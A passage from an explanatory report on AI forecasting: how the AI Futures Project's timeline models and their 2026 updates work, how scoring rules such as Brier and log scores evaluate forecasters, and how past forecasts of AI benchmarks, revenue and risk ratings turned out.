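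Simple arithmetic supports this objection. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 40 months, so the starting horizon hardly matters. An AI that can do 16-hour tasks would take 21 months to reach tasks that take a work-year, and one that can do only one-second tasks would take 36 months. With a constant four-month doubling time, the weaker AI would need 91 months. Under the accelerating curve, an error of more than 50,000-fold in the estimate of present-day AI's time horizon would change the forecast date by only 16 months.

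Lifland replied that some of the criticisms were correct, and the team revised the model, but he still defended the accelerating curve as plausible. titotal especially objected to people basing major life decisions on a weak model. Lifland answered that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that planning for slow progress is also a bet on a forecast.

A rough model can be better than an unexplained guess, but its users need to know which parts came from data. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The model was therefore only part of the support for those dates.

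The data don't yet settle whether the fall in the doubling time from seven months to about four is the start of continuous acceleration or a single change around 2024. Astral Codex Ten describes it as a single change that came when developers began letting models use more computation while answering. In that case, the doubling time would stay at about four months, and the table's constant-rate dates would be the better forecasts.

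### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the team replaced its earlier 2025 model with the AI Futures Model. The new model put fully automated coding three to five years later, largely because the team now assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

The new model tracks effective compute instead of extending a trend over time. In its original version, the forecaster estimates how METR's time horizon rises with effective compute and chooses the horizon that an automated coder would need. Together, these give the effective compute at which AI becomes an automated coder. The date then depends on how quickly developers reach that level of effective compute.

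Part of that growth comes from more chips and larger budgets, and part from research that improves the software. Research progress depends on how much coding people and AI can do, how much computation is available for experiments, and how well researchers choose which experiments to run, a skill the team calls research taste. As AI does more of the coding, researchers can run experiments sooner and find improvements faster. Effective compute then grows more quickly, and the resulting AI can do more of the coding.

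The feedback is limited because faster research doesn't produce more chips. By Epoch AI's figures, training computation grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows about 11-fold. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic research, algorithms would improve ninefold in a year and effective compute would grow about 32-fold. Effective compute would then double 46% more often. If the horizon rises in step with effective compute, a 28-month wait would shrink to about 19 months.

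The team runs the model many times with different input values to produce a probability distribution. Its range reflects the forecasters' uncertainty about the inputs, but not the chance that the model leaves out something important. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore use their judgement to adjust the result before publishing their own forecasts. Lifland has some evidence that this helps. The *AI 2027* model gave him a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he moved it to 2030 because he suspected unknown mistakes. By August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate.

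### The April and August 2026 updates

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project gives four reasons:

- METR had released a new version of its measure, which showed a faster trend.
- The team added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- Both forecasters shortened their estimate of the current doubling time, which had been 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now used four months and Lifland 4.5.
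- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon that he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The last two changes can explain most of Kokotajlo's 18-month shift. Over seven doublings, reducing the doubling time from 5.5 months to four saves about ten months, and cutting the requirement to a third saves about six more. METR's measurements supported the shorter doubling time. The lower requirement depended on his impression of one model, and another forecaster could reasonably have kept the higher one.

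The August update changed the method more than the dates, which became only slightly earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They also called the disagreement over the curve a major weakness, and titotal had made a similar argument.

They added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they tracked the amount above 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would have an uplift of about 20. The amount above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

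His starting value was very uncertain. A METR study had found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. Keeping his other two numbers fixed gives these dates, counted from August 2026:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Time to an uplift of 20 | Date |
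|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |

The doubling time also depends heavily on survey answers from Anthropic's staff. Their answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling about every two months. The forecasters chose longer doubling times, partly because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its release date. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the earlier figure is the median among 30 of the company's heaviest users of its coding tool, while the later one is a different kind of average.

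The team's other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The forecasters extended that relationship and guessed how much a company would earn once it had an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it can also rise because a company gets more customers or uses more of its chips to serve them.

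All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement justifies only a little more confidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method, and Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before he set his own. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters might have been unconsciously biased towards numbers that confirmed their views. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, reduced the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by 2035 to 80%.

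The team also clarified that its forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical delays such as government intervention, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about the question, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. A reader who expects regulation, a voluntary slowdown or a war would therefore forecast a later date, even if she agrees with every technical input.

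### The November update

In early November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

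On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. A 1.7-fold speed-up is much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because it applies to all progress, including the part that comes from extra chips. In the simple calculation above, algorithmic research would have to run about 2.5 times as fast to produce it.

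The team now focused on a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than an automated coder. AI reaches this milestone when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. All the forecasters now thought it would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

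They used several methods, with these results for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

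The February date shows how hard it is to update a model after a surprise. Fewer than 40 of 1,000 runs of Kokotajlo's August version would have had a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. The team kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. This is reasonable if only the model's inputs were wrong, but if its structure is wrong, the remaining runs could match November's figure for the wrong reasons and still give a bad forecast for 2027. When the team also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date became later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion, and warned that they had published quickly and might have made mistakes.

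The measurement is also uncertain. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, and METR said progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check how METR divided the acceleration between AI and other causes. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

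Other forecasters reacted less strongly. Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable doing so. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argues that the findings concern only AI research. An AI that can improve other AI systems might still lack the data it needs to outperform experts in other fields, and the investigation provided no evidence about whether it could do so.

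Tadepalli also questions how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, but he thinks Anthropic's researchers probably had more computation for experiments. If AI caused only 40% of the acceleration instead of 80%, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.4 instead of 1.7, and the team would have to keep a different set of runs.

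## Scoring a forecaster

Lifland, Zvi and Tadepalli all read METR's findings in November 2026 and reached different conclusions about 2027. One way to choose between forecasters is to check how accurate their past forecasts were. This requires a record of the probabilities they gave and the outcomes, plus a scoring rule, which is a formula that turns each probability and outcome into a number.

### Two scoring rules

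The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It is zero if that probability was 1 and negative otherwise, so scores closer to zero are better.

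Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that an AI system will pass a certain exam by December, and another gives 25%. If the system passes, the first has a Brier score of (1 − 0.10)², or 0.81, and the second has (1 − 0.25)², or 0.56.

| Forecast | Brier, if it passes | Brier, if it doesn't | Log, if it passes | Log, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 | −1.39 | −0.29 |

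The two rules agree here, but they treat extreme forecasts differently. If an event happens, people who gave it 1% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier score, 0.98 and 0.998, while their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Someone who gave it 0% gets a log score of minus infinity. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and goes bankrupt. Metaculus avoids the problem by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. The log score is the better choice for forecasts of unlikely disasters, because the Brier score barely distinguishes a 3% forecast from a 0.4% one.

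A forecaster's Brier score also depends on which version of the formula the tournament uses. The original version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the result, so a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

### Why both rules reward honesty

A simpler rule, which would score each forecaster by the probability she put on the outcome that occurred, would reward exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the chance of rolling a six with a fair die. Someone who honestly says 17% averages 0.72 points, while someone who says 5% averages 0.80.

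Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster expects her best score when she states what she believes. Suppose she believes the probability is p and states q. Her expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². She can't change the first term, and the second is a penalty that disappears only when q equals p. If she believes 25% and says 25%, she expects 0.1875. If she says 10% instead, she expects 0.21. Her expected log score also gets worse, from −0.56 to −0.65.

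Prizes can undo this, because if only the winner gets paid, someone in second place near the end has a reason to give extreme forecasts and hope for luck. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 contest, who deliberately structured the answers to "maximize my probability of winning". MacKay once did the reverse when he was leading his mathematics department's football forecasting tournament with a few games to go, switching to more cautious forecasts to protect his lead. A contest's final ranking can therefore partly reflect tactics.

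### Dates and quantities

Metaculus scores a forecast of a date or quantity by taking the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the correct value, so she does best by concentrating her probability close to the answer. The site adds a small constant to every curve, which prevents infinitely bad scores.

The log score ignores how close a forecaster's other predictions were to the actual date. Suppose Dana gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2029, 20% in 2030 and 20% in 2031, while Omar gives it 20% in 2030 and 80% in 2040. If it arrives in 2030, both get a log score of −1.61 when scored by year, because both gave 2030 a 20% chance.

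The continuous ranked probability score does account for distance. It treats the forecast as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Will it happen by the end of 2029?", and adds up their Brier scores. Dana loses 0.36 for 2029 and 0.04 for 2030, a total of 0.40. Omar loses 0.64 for every year from 2030 to 2039, a total of 6.4. This score is more suitable when a forecast that is off by one year is nearly as useful as a correct one, as in most planning.

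### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. To check, an evaluator groups her forecasts by probability and counts how many events in each group happened. Each group needs many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to ten independent events, there is about a 30% chance that five or fewer, or nine or more, will happen.

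A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being informative. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but gives no clue about who will win. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. Her calibration looks worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true. But her forecasts are more useful, and her average Brier score is better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

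The Brier score measures both calibration and resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose half of 20 events happen. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another forecaster says 90% for ten events, of which eight happen, and 10% for the other ten, of which two happen. Her overconfidence adds 0.01 to her score, the square of the gap between 90% and 80%. Her resolution subtracts 0.09, the square of the gap between 80% and the overall rate of 50%. Her score is 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.09, or 0.17. Lower scores are better, so she beats the first forecaster despite being less well calibrated.

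### Baselines and difficulty

Whether a Brier score of 0.12 is good depends on the questions. If AI systems break the record on a certain kind of test in nine years out of ten, someone who says 90% every year will average 0.09. A forecaster who scores 0.12 on those questions has done much better than someone who always says 50%, but worse than someone who knew only how often the record is broken.

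For AI measures that have grown steadily, the obvious baseline is the existing trend. Anyone who predicted in 2025 that METR's time horizon would be much longer a year later was right, but extending the trend in METR's earlier results would have given the same answer. To show more skill than that, a forecaster has to beat the trend, for example by anticipating when growth will speed up or slow down. The evaluator has to choose the trend before seeing the results, because the same forecast could easily score well against one trend and badly against another. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time predicts about an elevenfold increase, while a four-month doubling time predicts a 64-fold one.

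The difficulty of the questions can affect a forecaster's score much more than skill does. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compares seven language models as forecasters and attributes 85.2% of the variation in their Brier scores to the question and only 0.5% to the model. Seven models are too few to measure the 0.5% figure well, and people may differ more than these models did. Still, a forecaster who picks easy questions can expect a better score than a more skilful one who doesn't. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different questions.

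The remedy is to compare people on the same questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, suggest making everyone answer every question, or using the community's median for any question a forecaster skips. Metaculus's peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. If only two people forecast the exam question and the AI passes, the one who said 25% gets +92 and the one who said 10% gets −92. A good peer score is still easier to earn against careless forecasters.

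Even when forecasters answer identical questions, their average Brier scores depend mostly on close calls. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but can only say 50% on the other questions averages about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the close calls averages about 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. Anyone looking for a forecaster of AI disasters therefore needs separate scores on rare events.

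### Luck and shared causes

Even when everyone answers the same questions, luck can decide the ranking. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, considers 100 events that each have a true probability of 50%. One contestant always says 50%, and another says 40% or 60% at random. The second has about a 15% chance of getting the better score. By the same calculation, the chance falls to about 2% with 400 questions.

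More contestants make the problem worse. Aldous simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate person, and the most accurate never won. The best forecasters gave nearly identical answers and got nearly identical scores, while the others' errors varied so much that a few got lucky. The effect was weaker when even the best forecasters made sizeable errors. The simulation also assumes independent errors, which is unrealistic if people have read the same evidence.

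AI forecasters are also hard to score because many outcomes share a cause. If developers discover a better training method, benchmark scores in mathematics, coding and science may all rise within months. A forecaster who expected fast progress could be right on 20 questions because of that one discovery, and the 20 correct forecasts would be only slightly better evidence of skill than one.

When a forecaster's scores on different questions are positively correlated, the questions carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Education researchers face the same problem with students taught in groups. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the design effect as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation between any two members. If the scores on 20 questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 19, or 10.5.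 Dividing 20 by 10.5 gives 1.9, so the 20 questions carry about as much information as two independent ones.

| Correlation between scores | Worth of 20 questions | Worth of 100 questions | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, and the true figure for a set of AI questions is hard to estimate. But even a modest correlation limits how much an evaluator can learn by adding more questions of the same kind. She would learn more from a second period in which outcomes had different causes, which is why Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. They also point out that someone who treated one presidential candidate's victory as certain, and based every other forecast on it, would have about an even chance of looking excellent.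 Metaculus gives highly correlated questions less weight in some tournaments, which stops one event from dominating the total score but doesn't add independent evidence.

### Verdicts without probabilities

Many public forecasters give no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier or log score for them. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. A year later its authors grade them as hits, partials or misses. For the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate depends on what they do with the partials:

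| Rule | All 69 predictions | The 10 from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Count only hits | 48% | 20% |
| Give partials half credit | 57% | 45% |
| Leave partials out | 59% | 40% |
| Count partials as hits | 67% | 70% |

The forecasters publish the first two figures for the whole record and explain every verdict, which is much more than most commentators do. They also warn readers to be suspicious of the partial verdicts, because they grade their own forecasts. A forecast can be graded partial if it got the event right but its size wrong, or the trend right but the leading company wrong, so another grader could easily disagree.

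More importantly, none of these percentages measures skill. Suppose the authors had given every prediction a 50% chance. With partials counted as misses, their Brier score would be 0.25 and their calibration would be very good. If they had given every prediction a 90% chance, the same verdicts would produce a score of 0.43. They argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the events they predict are unlikely. A 48% success rate would be impressive if similar events usually happened 10% of the time, but they published no base rates, so readers can't check.

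Verdicts also discard information about timing. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The prediction was marked as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A forecast that spread its probability over several years would have earned some credit for the event, while still losing points for the probability it placed too early.

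### Choosing forecasters and questions afterwards

If 300 people guess the results of ten coin tosses, about 16 will get at least eight right. Similarly, a search for people who foresaw the AI progress of 2026 will find some, whether or not they had any skill. A fair test chooses the forecasters first and then scores them on new questions. The Good Judgment Project did this when it put its top performers into elite teams each year. According to a study that Aldous quotes, these superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two more years, over hundreds of questions. That is good evidence that the project had found skill as well as luck.

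Evaluators can also bias a record by scoring only the questions that have already closed. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether AI will do various things by 2035, and it does 30 of them by 2028 and a total of 60 by 2035. In 2028 only the 30 successes have closed, so a forecaster who gave 95% to every question has a Brier score of 0.0025, while one who gave 60% has 0.16. When all 100 have closed in 2035, their scores are 0.36 and 0.24, so the forecaster who gave 60% has the better score.

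Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of one set of questions used to test language models, and at least 10% of another, had closed early in this way. The simplest remedy is to score a question only if its deadline has passed. Metaculus instead averages each score over the question's full planned lifetime and counts the days after an early result as zero. This rule can give a small score to a forecaster who was right, but without it she could gain by forecasting almost 100% at the start, when only a "yes" can close the question, and lowering her forecast later.

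Scores also depend on the official outcome being correct. Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially, and researchers who used an AI search tool to determine outcomes reported errors on 1% to 5% of questions. If 2% of outcomes are wrong, someone who is 99.9% sure of an event gets a better average log score by saying 98%. A disputed outcome can also change a ranking. On a set of 20 questions, reversing one outcome moves the average Brier score of someone who said 90% on that question by 0.04. An evaluator can calculate the scores under both outcomes and report whether the ranking changes.

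### From next year to 2040

Hardly anyone has a scored record on forecasts as distant as 2040. Muehlhauser (2019) looked for old forecasts covering at least ten years in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found that most were too vague to score or lacked probabilities or a baseline. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, for example, gave no criteria for what would count. Philip Tetlock's first large study of expert judgement included questions up to 25 years ahead, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published it in 2005. Accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead, though Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than he had assumed. Most of the Good Judgment Project's questions closed within six months.

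Some skills probably carry over from short-range to long-range forecasts. A forecaster with a good short-range record has shown that she can turn evidence into sensible probabilities and revise them when the evidence changes. A poor record is a useful warning too. If she gives events a 90% chance of happening within a year and only 60% of them do, her range for 2040 is probably too narrow.

But short-range questions may not test the beliefs that determine a forecast for 2040. Two people can agree about how quickly AI's time horizon will grow until 2028 and still disagree about whether an automated coder needs a horizon of one year or 125 years. They will get the same scores on that growth until 2028, so their scores can't show who is right about the horizon needed. Even if their short-range forecasts differ slightly, one result is only weak evidence. If one person's theory gives an event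 an 80% chance and the other's gives it 60%, the odds in favour of the first theory rise by a third when the event happens.

The arrival of AGI, too, would give only limited evidence about which forecaster was better, because it would be a single result. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 10% chance by 2040 and another gives it 25%. If it arrives by then, the odds that the second had the better probability rise by a factor of 2.5. If it doesn't, the odds that the first did rise by a factor of only 1.2. Neither result would outweigh strong reasons for preferring the other forecaster.

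Evaluators can at least score the assumptions behind a distant forecast as each becomes testable. Crox did this for the growth rates in Davidson's model and found a large error years before anyone could judge the model's date for AGI. Muehlhauser's employer, Open Philanthropy, planned to keep attaching probabilities to its long-range forecasts so that it could eventually learn whether they were any good.

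## How past AI forecasts turned out

Several groups have now scored AI forecasts whose deadlines have passed. Forecasters most often underestimated AI progress on tests and exams, especially when forecasting several years ahead. They made large errors in both directions about what AI would do outside the laboratory. Most of these records cover the same few years, so it matters who made the forecasts and which questions they answered.

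### Exams and mathematics contests

In one of the early tests, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts between 2021 and 2023 of how AI would score on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. According to Sarma and colleagues, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and superforecasters on the site Hypermind made the largest errors. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. By the second year machine-learning researchers were better calibrated than before, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

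The XPT, the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, gives a more detailed picture. Its 169 participants finished forecasting shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had closed, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what AI then achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
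|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results surprised both groups, but the superforecasters more. How much this favours the experts depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, multiplying each group's probabilities gives about a 1-in-500 chance of all four under the experts' forecasts and about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters', a ratio of roughly 65 to 1. But better language models helped with all four. If a single cause determined all four, only the least likely result would count, and the ratio would fall to 8.6% against 2.3%, or less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is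 probably between the two, and closer to the lower figure.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. One reason may be that superforecasters tended to expect less change, which hurt them on AI and helped them on climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with the 0.32 million superforecasters expected and the 0.60 million experts expected.

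Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median forecast beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

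The organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-range views deserved more trust. They compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. So a reader can't use these scores to choose between the experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI and the superforecasters' 0.38%. But the 38 questions also covered bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons, and someone who predicts the price of hydrogen well may not be a better judge of AI risk. The four AI results are too few to test separately, especially since they probably share a cause.

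More of the tournament's questions close in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers around the start of 2025 to forecast the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people, in collaboration with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Five of the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research:

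| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems in Python | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

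On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of a strong human solution.

This record is much better than the XPT's. The forecasters correctly expected large gains in a single year. Their main miss was Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores would attract scrutiny.

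The survey's combined forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but this is less impressive than it looks because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24% on the benchmark, compared with the previous best of 2%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median after it was about 10% too high. The starting and final scores also weren't fully comparable, because OpenAI measured the 24% itself, while Epoch AI measured the outcome. Epoch AI's own best score for o3 was 18.7%.

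The outcomes also have problems. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the median forecaster's error from about 6 points to 13.

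SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast, 88%, was clearly too high. Respondents argued that companies were training their models specifically for it and that scores usually rise quickly once they pass the halfway mark. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right, but it also found that all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems. The median forecast therefore required one model to solve more problems than all of these models combined.

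### Danger, money and public concern

The same respondents forecast how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. Under the company's 2023 safety framework, each type of risk could be low, medium, high or critical. The median forecaster gave these chances of a higher rating by the end of the year:

| Risk | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
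| Acting without human control | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |

For the three questions with an outcome, these probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. Three questions are too few to show much about skill, and the outcome depended on the company's judgement as well as the models' abilities.

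The most interesting error was on the weapons question. Many respondents argued that AI wouldn't invent a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the rating could also rise if AI gave useful help to someone with only basic training, which these respondents hadn't expected.

The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December's revenue multiplied by 12) was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure can therefore account for about 40% of the error. The rest came from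 revenue growing faster than forecast, by nearly fivefold in a year.

By contrast, the forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or technological change as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it reached only about 0.6%. This question is a demanding test of concern, because someone can worry a lot about AI and still name the cost of living first. But the forecasters knew the question and had the earlier results, so they could have taken this into account.

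About a third of respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the benchmark results, but only 58% contained the revenue figure.

### Who answered, and who came top

The AI Digest recruited respondents mostly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% by 2040. The AI Impacts respondents gave a 50% chance of it by 2042. Three-quarters of the AI Digest group thought there was more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

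Epoch AI thinks these forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks but had mixed results on real-world effects, perhaps because they had less data on those effects. It adds that even people this confident about AI greatly underestimated its revenue, so AI may be more important than they thought. That conclusion is reasonable for revenue, but so few sceptics took part that the survey can't show how a typical AI researcher would have done. Sceptics might have been further off on benchmark gains and closer on public concern.

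Accuracy on the benchmark questions also didn't indicate who was right about AGI. People who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did slightly better on these questions than people who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups disagree partly about what benchmarks mean. A forecaster who thinks high benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability can expect scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is decades away.

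The survey's leaderboard is a rough list of top AI forecasters, but it covers only one year and 11 questions, one of which had no outcome. The well-known forecaster Peter Wildeford came 14th. Ajeya Cotra came third, even though her own review of her answers shows that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and that her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was only a little better than the median. She had registered her answers in December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement.

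Her next set of forecasts closes at the end of 2026. Her median forecast for the same three companies' annualised revenue is $110 billion, with a one-in-five chance of less than $60 billion and a one-in-five chance of more than $300 billion. She expects METR's longest reported time horizon to be 24 hours. A second year of results will be better evidence of her skill than her rank in the first.

### The AI Futures Project grades its scenario

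*AI 2027* is a story with dated predictions, so its creators could later compare its pace with that of real events. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) concludes that the quantities they had forecast were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace.

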